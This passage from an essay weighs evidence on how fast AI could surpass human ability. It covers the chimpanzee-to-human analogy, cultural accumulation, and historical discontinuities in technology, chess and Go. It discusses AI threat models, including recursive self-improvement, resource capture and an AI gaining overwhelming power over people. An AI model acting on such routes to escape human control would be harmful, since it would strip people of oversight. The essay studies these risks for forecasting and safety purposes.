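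The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that the change in software was modest. Yudkowsky compared human intelligence to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. The two brains look similar in anatomical drawings, but nobody has measured how much the algorithms changed. If we call the change small because the brains look alike, and also credit it with most of the gain, we assume the steep returns that the argument was supposed to prove. Someone who thinks that the software changed a lot, or that culture produced most of the gain, can accept all the measurements of brain size and still keep the logarithmic law.

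Yudkowsky's argument from energy is better. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were of little use, the brain would then evolve to be smaller, saving energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This fits the idea that design and computing power multiply each other's effects.

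However, being slightly cleverer than its neighbours may greatly increase an animal's number of offspring if it helps the animal outwit rivals or attract mates. Evolution could therefore keep enlarging brains even if each enlargement added little ability. Yudkowsky accepted that sexual selection could inflate the returns to intelligence in this way, and that an AI working on protein folding would get no such bonus for being slightly better.

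The same problem affects Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record. He noted that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if progress had become steadily harder. A critic can answer that selection on brains grew stronger and offset the increasing difficulty. Yudkowsky replied that each mutation must still have been quite valuable. A gene with an advantage of only 0.1 per cent would have a 0.2 per cent chance of spreading through the same population of 500,000, and would need about 26,000 generations to do so. This rules out tiny gains in fitness, but a small gain in ability could still have produced a sizeable gain in fitness.

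He also tried to apply the curve to engineering. Human designers can produce designs that evolution almost never finds, such as freely rotating wheels, so he expected each stage to be easier for them than for evolution. If they took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they took another ninety to match modern humans.

AI has not followed that path. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a program that learns games, as better than chimpanzees across a wide variety of tasks but less deeply general. Systems with such uneven abilities may never pass through a stage comparable to *Homo erectus*. If so, the speed of the last steps in the evolution of human intelligence is a poor guide to how quickly developers will bring AI to that level.

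### What evolution was selecting for

In a 2018 essay, Christiano accepted that human abilities may have risen abruptly but denied that AI would have to do the same. He argued that chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, a largely separate task from developing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes may well have existed that would have made them much better at technology, but selection did not favour them. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors reproduce, evolution improved them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along.

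*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a company that makes increasingly brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When somebody sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump is possible only because the company neglected something obviously profitable for years.

Christiano gave two reasons why evolution would neglect culture. It does not select skills for their value to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge, even though the group may gain a great deal. These limits apply less to AI developers. If general reasoning is valuable, Christiano expected developers to accept slower or more expensive AIs to get it, so it would first appear in AIs too weak to transform the world.

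He also used probability to limit how strongly the case could support a belief in steep places. Suppose that the space of minds is smooth, and that evolution would then have a chance p of neglecting a trait and later improving it rapidly. A jump like the human one would have at least that chance of happening without any steep place, so seeing the jump can multiply the odds in favour of a steep place by at most 1/p. If p were 30 per cent, someone who began with a 20 per cent belief in steep places could rise to about 45 per cent at most.

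Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) by dividing the dispute into two questions and giving rough probabilities for each. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

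On the first question, Ngo considered why no other animal has culture anywhere near as advanced as ours:

- Perhaps advanced culture is of little use to animals without human-like general and social skills. He gave this a 40 per cent chance of being the main explanation.
- Perhaps it would be useful but evolution does not select for it directly, as Christiano's argument requires (45 per cent).
- Perhaps it is too complex for such animals to acquire (15 per cent).

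If culture failed to evolve in chimpanzees because it was not useful enough or too complex, the jump comes from how abilities depend on one another, and AI might run into the same dependence. Ngo doubted that evolution had overlooked culture, because altruism faces similar obstacles and has evolved in many animals, probably among relatives first. But he could also imagine people breeding useful cultural skills into chimpanzees over a few thousand years, so he rated Christiano's explanation highly.

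On the second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers overlook things too. Much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple ones in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspected that someone who had never seen animals learn from one another would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

A reader multiplied Ngo's figures and found that Christiano's argument has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding if it needs both answers to be yes. The reader concluded that Ngo should have moved a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo had moved only a little, and explained that at each level of the argument he became less confident that they were still discussing the right thing.

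Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that Ngo's questions missed the point. He imagined a physics student who, after years of study, needs abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it quickly. A graph of the student's skill in algebra would show a sudden leap, because the student had been learning physics until then. The graph could not be used to tell whether people usually learn algebra in leaps. Shah similarly held that evolution was not selecting for culture. Developers could be as short-sighted as evolution and still make continuous progress, provided they kept judging AIs by their usefulness.

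Shah's argument depends on whether developers select for the abilities that matter. Ngo doubted this because developers may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3, which was trained to predict text. Such training can produce abilities that nobody aimed at. But developers also test finished models, keep the useful ones and adjust their methods, whereas evolution never selected for technological ability in this way. Particular abilities could therefore appear abruptly while AI's overall usefulness rises much more evenly.

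### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's explanation did not address the main point. Whatever evolution was selecting for, he argued, it produced humans by adding relatively few genes to an animal that was good only at chimpanzee-like tasks. Our ancestors used their brains to chip hand axes and outwit one another, and people later used the same kind of brain for nuclear engineering. He took this to show that a designer can produce competence in many fields at once, and that this remains possible even if the designer has a different aim.

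He conceded to Christiano that if people optimise for generality, the curve should look at least somewhat different from the one that led to humans. He also found it plausible that general reasoning would first appear in an AI much cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But he saw no reason why such an AI would stay weak for years after somebody ran it on a hundred times as much hardware.

Yudkowsky also distinguished technology, thinking ability and effect on the world, which people tend to merge. Each can rise smoothly while the next one jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which an AI's IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. If human evolution was like this, power rose steeply with ability, and that steep rise shows little about the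 design of minds.

Christiano asked for earlier examples. He argued that if AIs can go straight from being almost useless to transforming the world, some products should go straight from being almost useless to earning enormous sums. He predicted instead that coding assistants would start out crude and improve gradually until they were speeding up programming a great deal. Yudkowsky offered AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a case of a sudden advance, but he expected regulation to keep useful products from spreading quickly. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if coding tools either stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

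Coding assistants have since improved over many releases, much as Christiano expected. This supports his view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had ruled out very little in advance.

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, found reasons to set the human case aside and then returned to the default. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the selection argument as positive evidence for a gradual takeoff. The argument only weakens one piece of evidence for a jump, so the evidence for smoothness has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of other technologies. But the selection argument does largely undermine the chimpanzee comparison. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the comparison should carry limited weight, and remarks that Yudkowsky keeps using it despite his own advice to reason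 about mechanisms instead of analogies.

### How much of the gap is culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the Earth mainly because of what they learn from one another, much less because individuals are good at solving problems alone. His examples include European explorers who starved where local people had lived for generations. The explorers had ordinary human brains but did not know how to find and prepare the local food.

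Vinding (2020) stresses in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great leap in human power came long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and the timing supports him. Brains had reached modern size by about 300,000 years ago, but farming, writing and science all belong to roughly the last 12,000 years. For most of this period, people had brains of modern size without anything like their present power.

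In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, whose simulations suggest how culture can take off without a large change in individual minds. Suppose a skill passes from person to person and each learner copies it correctly with probability p. Counting the person who starts the chain, its expected length is

1 / (1 − p)

On average, the skill lasts for ten people at 90 per cent accuracy, twenty at 95 per cent and a hundred at 99 per cent. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, a relative gain of about 6 per cent, therefore doubles how long the skill lasts.

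The same formula describes how much a society can know. Suppose each generation keeps a share p of what the previous one knew and adds ten discoveries of its own. Its knowledge levels off at 100 items if p is 90 per cent, 200 if it is 95 per cent and 1,000 if it is 99 per cent, even though individuals in all three societies make the same number of discoveries.

This supports the idea of a threshold. If a species' memory and social skills improved steadily, its culture would grow slowly at first and then very fast. The threshold becomes sharper if each skilled person teaches several others. If each teaches two pupils, a skill tends to die out when each pupil has less than a 50 per cent chance of learning it, and can spread through the population when the chance is above 50 per cent. A reader of Ngo's essay objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species would cross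 many small thresholds at different times. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought copying accuracy would matter more where one skill depends on another.

For AI, however, the formula weakens the analogy, because AI systems don't start below this threshold. A language model learns from a written record that took people thousands of years to build, and copying the model reproduces without error everything it learned. With p at 100 per cent, knowledge no longer levels off, but it grows only as fast as each generation adds discoveries. Slightly better copying can't produce another large gain, so a developer who wants one must increase the rate of discovery by running more AIs, faster ones or more capable ones.

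Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection in 2013. He suggested that people might be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, because they can't transfer whole skills to one another or duplicate their best thinkers. Thousands of copies of Einstein with direct access to one another's thoughts might gain far more from culture than we do. But he also acknowledged that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little may bring most of the benefit, in which case a thousand perfect sharers could still lose to a hundred million poor ones. In reply, he pointed out that the printing press improved the sharing of knowledge long after speech and writing, and that enormous gains followed.

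Culture also cannot replace individual ability altogether. Yudkowsky imagined chimpanzees with devices in their brains that passed skills directly from one to another, and doubted that they would understand linear algebra even after a million years. Human brains were probably necessary for human culture. But then we cannot say how much of the gap is due to brains and how much to culture, just as we cannot divide the area of a rectangle between its length and its width. An argument for a crucial optimisation depends on how much a change in brain design adds by itself, and the moon landing does not measure this because human brains, writing and a large population achieved it together.

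### Pope's argument that AI training has no such bottleneck

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope extended the cultural explanation into a general argument against the analogy. He argued that in most species, each animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Human culture let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge began to grow at the speed of learning instead of the speed of evolution.

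Pope supported this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second over a twenty-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. He thought this difference in speed explained why humans advanced suddenly even though, in his view, individual brains improved smoothly.

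AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They use most of the computing power for a new model on one large training run, and the model keeps what it learns. Some researchers have tried using a slow outer process to design fast inner learners. In one well-known method, the inner learning took ten to forty times as much computation as the outer, and a later study got almost the same results with nearly all the inner learning removed. Pope saw no untapped billionfold gain that a new design could suddenly provide.

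Developers throw away some learning when they train each model from scratch. But if every model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the latest, so reusing everything they learned would help only a little.

One reply is that Pope explains how fast culture grew once it had started, but not why our ancestors passed the bottleneck when chimpanzees did not. If the cause was a small change in the brain, then a small change in design did have a huge effect, as step 3 claims. Pope can answer that the effect was huge only because so much learning had been going to waste, and that a similar change would have a smaller effect where less is wasted.

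Another reply is that AI has its own bottleneck. When a copy of a language model works something out during a task, the other copies normally don't learn it unless somebody saves the result or trains on it. If developers found a way to merge everything the copies learn, the model's knowledge might grow much faster.

The size of this reserve can be estimated from the earlier example of a training cluster, where the 2.9 million copies would produce about 250 trillion tokens in 100 days, three times as many as the training data contained. Tokens from new experience could be worth much more than old text, and companies may use several clusters to run a popular model. Still, a ratio of three or even thirty is far smaller than a billion, so the calculation supports Pope's view.

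Byrnes doubts that current training is the right comparison, because he expects a new kind of AI that learns without outside data, as humanity did. This objection depends on his separate argument for a new paradigm, since the chimpanzee comparison cannot show that one is coming.

Pope thought a fast takeoff could still come from AIs that do AI research, or from AIs that seek out and learn from new data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than people can. The first route would be recursive self-improvement. The second would be a form of resource capture and need not involve recursive self-improvement, since the AI could acquire knowledge without changing how it learns. Pope expected either route to produce a smaller jump than culture gave humans, and to give developers more opportunity to experiment along the way.

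### Could anything stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees?

Even if capability rose steeply between chimpanzees and humans, there may be no comparable rise above the human level. Vinding argues that people can understand a more powerful intelligence in ways that chimpanzees can never understand us. For instance, we can use physics, game theory and the theory of evolution to predict that its resources will be finite and that different patterns of information within it will compete for them. Chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of human politics or science.

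This difference is real, but understanding something in outline isn't enough to compete with it. A person can learn how a chess program searches for moves and still lose to it every time. An AI could therefore have overwhelming power over people who fully understood the general principles of its behaviour.

A more ambitious version of the objection holds that human minds are already fully general, so no mind could think thoughts that we can't. Yudkowsky discussed this idea through a Greg Egan novel in which human-level minds can think about anything thinkable. The idea is naturally inspired by the computer science result that a very simple machine can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. A patient person with unlimited paper could in principle imitate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. But someone who could not understand linear algebra before the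 exercise would still not understand it afterwards, and the exercise would take far too long to be useful. Universality in this sense does not limit how much faster or better another mind could be.

The objection still exposes a gap in the evidence, because the chimpanzee comparison shows that one big threshold existed below the present human level, but not how many lie above it. Yudkowsky expected more thresholds because people lack useful abilities, such as expanding onto new hardware, rewriting their own thought processes and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are reasons to expect an AI to surpass us, but they don't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

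### One lineage, observed from the inside

The comparison also rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* examines other animals of different intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards, but their greater intelligence has not given them anything like the control over leopards that people have over both chimpanzees and leopards. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people but do not control other species.

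An advocate can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which chimpanzees have not reached. That may be true, and it is close to what Yudkowsky believes. But then the other animals don't support the rule, and the only evidence for the threshold is human dominance, which the threshold was introduced to explain.

A further problem is that the people drawing the inference belong to a lineage that succeeded. Even if human-level intelligence almost never evolves, every species that has it will have a history in which all the necessary steps occurred. Yudkowsky imagines two locks, one that takes anything up to 20 hours to open and another that takes anything up to 200, with every time in each range equally likely. The few people who open both within two hours will have spent, on average, no longer on the harder lock than on the easier one. A species that evolved intelligence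 therefore cannot judge how hard a step was from how quickly its ancestors took it.

This effect probably matters less for the last few million years than one might expect. Very unlikely steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. If there were five in four billion years, the chance of a given step coming within six million years of the previous one would be under 1 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that the passage from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short to include a very unlikely step. A single case can thus show that natural selection produced this change without extraordinary luck, but not how often other routes to intelligence would include a similar jump.

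### The parallel argument from differences among people

Differences among humans seem to offer a larger sample. Yudkowsky's example was von Neumann, whose scientific output was far more than twice that of an average scientist, though nobody supposes his brain was twice as large. Everyone has nearly the same genes and the same brain design, so here too a small biological difference seems to go with a large difference in results. Brain size does not explain the difference, since its correlation with IQ is about 0.3. It statistically accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease may produce part of that.

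This is good evidence that a mind can be far more productive than the average human mind without much more hardware. It is weaker evidence that a small improvement can produce a large jump in ability. Scientific output exaggerates differences in ability because the first person to solve a problem gets the credit and anyone a month behind gets almost none. Training, colleagues and access to good problems also widen the gap in output. And people fill the whole range between the average scientist and von Neumann, which suggests that ability can increase gradually.

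Even the smartest people have not come close to dominating everyone else through intelligence alone. Von Neumann depended on the same institutions and accumulated knowledge as his colleagues, and he could not copy himself as an AI could.

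## How often past technologies jumped ahead of trend

The chimpanzee comparison rests on a single case. The history of technology offers many more, a good number of them with records of speed, size, cost and power. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) used such records to look for discontinuities, or jumps.

### Thirty-eight trends

The researchers started from inventions that looked like possible jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton. They found some through their own reading and others by offering the public a bounty for suggestions. For each invention they looked for something measurable, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and gathered past figures. This gave them 38 trends in 21 areas.

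They then calculated how many years each new record was ahead of trend. They counted jumps of more than ten years and judged whether each was "robust", meaning that it clearly broke with a well-defined trend. When the data are noisy or sparse, an apparent jump may only mean that earlier figures are missing.

| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one | Events that caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
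| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 | 63 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 | 29 |
| More than 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| More than 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The table shows why the investigation can report jumps in 20 of 38 trends while *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists only ten events. The 20 trends are those with any jump of more than ten years of progress, even where the record is messy, whereas each of the ten events clearly exceeded a century of progress. Events and trends also don't match one to one. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser broke three different records for the height of structures, and two telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866, each caused a jump in the speed of messages across the Atlantic. In total, the ten events produced 14 jumps in 12 trends.

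### What caused the largest jumps

Nuclear weapons relied on a new physical principle. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Chemical explosives had doubled in power twice in a millennium, and the bomb added eleven more doublings, which would have taken over 5,000 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Grace lists several possible reasons why it was so large. Fission releases far more energy than chemical reactions do, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Also, by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at huge expense, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

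A new material caused the jump in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The best theory seemed to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, did so above 90 kelvin. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so this jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

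The *Great Eastern*, a one-off British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of trend. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, apparently made it that large because he thought such a ship would be a good idea. It never filled its holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged by 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners. That put them 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast weapons could be carried across the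 Atlantic.

Intercontinental missiles brought another jump, of about 500 years, in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots. Grace points out that anyone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this jump. An AI design might likewise improve for years while lacking one ability it needs to be useful. People who tracked the design would then have some warning, but people who tracked only the best available product would have almost none.

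None of the ten events was a case of resource capture. Heavy spending made some of them possible, but none of the trends investigated measured one party's share of anything. The data are therefore mainly relevant to crucial optimisations.

Several famous inventions did not produce a clear jump. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. The printing press cut the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43, but output did not clearly jump above its earlier trend. Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are unreliable. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of a trend only two years long.

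### Why 32 per cent is too high

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a robust jump of more than a century. A technology chosen at random would be less likely to have one, because the researchers picked trends in which they suspected jumps. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The selection effect could be very strong. If only 5 per cent of all trends contained such a jump, but researchers were ten times as likely to pick them, trends with jumps would make up about 34 per cent of the sample. However, the investigation covered only part of the history of some trends, so it may have missed jumps.

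It's also hard to turn the results into a forecast. Trends averaged 0.001 large robust jumps per year, and 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps. For a field that sets 50 records in 20 years, the yearly rate implies about a 2 per cent chance of at least one such jump in that time, while the rate per data point implies about 50 per cent. Fifty per cent is probably much too high, since a field that breaks records so often is likely taking small steps. But 2 per cent may be too low for a modern field, because a year of research now involves far more work than it did in ancient Egypt, and most of the jumps happened after 1800.

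Grace noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If AI followed this pattern, a crucial optimisation would bring both a head start and faster progress afterwards. Grace regarded the pattern as a quick observation that needed checking.

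### Sempere's fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection effect by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He read briefly about each one and judged whether it had ever made a sudden advance. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He classed 12 of the advances (24 per cent of the list) as big, including those in aviation, aluminium, radar and the copying of DNA. He guessed that a third of those 12, or 8 per cent of the list, would pass the test for a large, robust jump.

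One of the AI Impacts investigators objected that Sempere's categories differ greatly in breadth. Robotics, for example, includes many technologies, so it has many more chances to contain a jump than condoms do. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each group, although the broad entries had more medium-sized ones. The list has only 50 entries, so this is weak evidence either way.

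Critics also questioned particular entries, such as the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, which Sempere thought was probably a big jump. Early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the existing type, and the number of computations a dollar could buy kept rising at about the same rate when they appeared in 1959. Sempere relied on his own judgement because he wanted to include advances that nobody had measured well. This let him count some real jumps that a stricter method would miss, but he also counted some that careful measurement would show were not jumps.

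A further objection is that the 24 per cent figure covers a technology's whole history, whereas a hard takeoff requires a jump around the time AI reaches roughly human level. Sempere's yearly estimate is therefore more useful. He rounded his stricter figure up to 10 per cent and guessed that a technology that jumps has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. Multiplying these gives 0.1 per cent a year, the same as the average in the AI Impacts data. For AI he raised the figures to 30 per cent and 2 per cent, but said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

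### The choice of measure

The same invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no jump on another. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but slower than a ship for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

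The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship size was growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Jumps were most common on measures of a single product feature, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends in this group averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's main purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day. These averaged only 0.3 jumps each, none larger than a century of progress. Six trends are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that designers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War could fire a shell 25 miles into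 the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

By analogy, an AI is more likely to jump ahead on one benchmark than in general usefulness. But a jump in one feature can decide a conflict. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city, even if ordinary bombs could have done the same damage at the same cost.

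Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people who like smooth graphs can find some industry and some measure that produce them. He thought that, with hindsight, one could even draw a smooth graph for the atomic bomb by dividing destruction by the whole industry's spending. A reader of Sempere's work argued that we should ask whether a change is sudden for the people it affects, rather than whether it looks continuous on a graph. European ships may have improved gradually, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth graph, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of a crucial optimisation, because a rival's steady progress can also take people by surprise.

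### Chess and Go

Games avoid some of these problems because programs are built to win and are measured by whether they do. The best record of progress in computer chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years' progress in the association's ratings between 1984 and 2018.

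The largest break came in 2007 or 2008. AI Impacts earlier dated it to 2007 and estimated it at a little over five years of progress, while the chess study gives 2008 and four years. Around that time, the association moved some programs to a faster computer, just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. AI Impacts quotes a 2013 report that found large jumps in two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed, which suggests that Rybka caused part of the jump. But *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* argues that the jump is peculiar to the Swedish list and says that similar lists don't show it.

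Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 shocked the public, but computer chess ratings did not jump ahead of trend. The top program on the Swedish rating list did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

The case for a jump is stronger in Go, although an early version of AlphaGo was close to the trend on the figures Christiano gave in 2021, during his exchange with Yudkowsky. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and DeepMind followed it with much stronger systems, including AlphaZero. Before AlphaGo, Go programs had been improving by about one stone a year since 1980, a stone being the unit of handicap given to a weaker player. The early version of AlphaGo was four or five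 stones better than the best program of four years before, and about one of those stones came from more computing power.

AlphaZero was further ahead of trend. Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, when earlier programs had improved by about 200 points a year. That is 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for extra computing power during play, and a further amount because programs that play against versions of themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final guess was about ten years.

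Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, since someone might have picked that unit to make the result look predictable in hindsight. He also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and doubted that the earlier programs had been so good. Christiano pointed out that people had invested very little in Go programs before DeepMind arrived. If so, AlphaZero is evidence that progress on a neglected problem can jump ahead by about a decade when a rich company takes it up. AI Impacts also mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a jump in playing several games with one system. It had not investigated this, and asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into that goal.

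### Modern chess programs on old computers

A steady record could still hide a hardware overhang, if existing machines could have run better programs. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Christiano offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for experiments that could separate the contributions of software and hardware to progress in chess. He chose chess for its long history and clear measures of performance. A commenter replied that a long history implies unusually slow progress, so chess may be a poor guide to AI as a whole.

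*Measuring hardware overhang* had already reported one such experiment, which estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. The experiment limited how many positions the program could examine, simulated 10,000 games and matched the results to the speeds of old processors, rather than using old machines. A 2021 repeat by the same author used a better measure of processor speed, which moved the date to 1997. Real home-computer programs reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was roughly nine years.

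*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which repeated the experiment, also measured how much playing strength Stockfish loses with less computing power. In each row of the table, Stockfish can search a sixteenth as many positions as in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
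| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Reading the table upwards shows how much a chess program would gain by capturing computers. Sixteen times the computing power adds about 900 points to the slowest version but fewer than 100 to the version in the second row. Another program, Houdini 3, kept gaining for longer as computing power increased, so the shrinking gains may partly reflect Stockfish's design. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a system near the top of its field would gain much from more hardware alone.

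*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same years, processors of similar price became only about eight times as fast. The author credited better algorithms with 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in rating. The range is wide because Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in tests against earlier versions of Stockfish, but by only 379 on a list that includes many other programs. All the games were very short, and the result might differ in longer ones.

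A crucial optimisation would have to bring something like a 32-fold gain in efficiency. Here that gain took eight years and ten major releases, an average factor of about 1.4 per release. There was an overhang, in the sense that anyone who somehow obtained Stockfish 8 in 1997 would have been years ahead. But programmers found the improvements gradually, so nobody could get the whole gain at once.

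Steady growth in computing power may also have helped to keep past progress smooth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a study of chess, Go and three other fields, attributes 49 to 94 per cent of their improvement to computing power, and finds that it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Computing power grew at a fairly steady exponential rate for decades, which would make performance rise in a fairly straight line. That smoothness is weak evidence of what would happen if one project's computing power suddenly multiplied, though the gain might be modest.

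### How unevenly gains are distributed

The historical data give some support to Hanson's view that ability comes from many modest innovations. Grace found that large robust jumps supplied an average of 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps, even in a sample chosen for its jumps. Such jumps were uncommon, but in the trends that had at least one, they supplied an average of 38 per cent of the progress.

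In 2018 Hanson suggested a test based on citations. Larger advances should attract more citations, and the spread of citations is remarkably similar across most fields after adjusting for each field's average. If machine learning advanced in unusually large steps, he argued, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. This would be useful evidence about the field so far, but researchers also cite papers for convenient tools and data, and past citations can't reveal an insight that nobody has had yet.

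### Is AI an ordinary technology?

After the 2020 update, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. AI Impacts had found no convincing reason to think they were more likely in AI than in other technologies, but considered the question open. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars and almost everything else. He said Yudkowsky seemed to be predicting something like nuclear weapons, which Christiano considered the outer limit of what was plausible. Yudkowsky replied that he expected AI to be different from all of these technologies, which was much of the reason he feared it.

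In 2021, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, debated how much weight such history deserves. Shah was willing to start from about a 5 per cent chance of a jump and change it if he learned something specific about AI. Bensinger imagined someone in 1800 who hears that totally new physics will one day produce a bomb able to destroy a city. He argued that this person should think about physics, however crudely, to estimate how much more than a city the bomb might destroy, because the history of boats and buildings would be nearly useless. Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to depart from the usual rate, but he saw no equivalent in AI because he did not think the human brain was fundamentally different from an artificial neural network.

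Bensinger answered that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans. He compared Shah's method to worrying that a bookshop might not have a certain book because most shops don't sell books. The analogy works only if the human case is good evidence about AI, so it has the same weaknesses as the chimpanzee comparison. Ngo thought history could still help in a more limited way, by showing how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones.

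A starting estimate of 5 per cent is easier to overturn than it sounds. It would rise to 50 per cent given evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI is about to jump ahead of trend as if it isn't. That evidence has to come from AI research itself, because records of ships, bridges and explosives can't provide it.

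## How large single advances in AI methods have been

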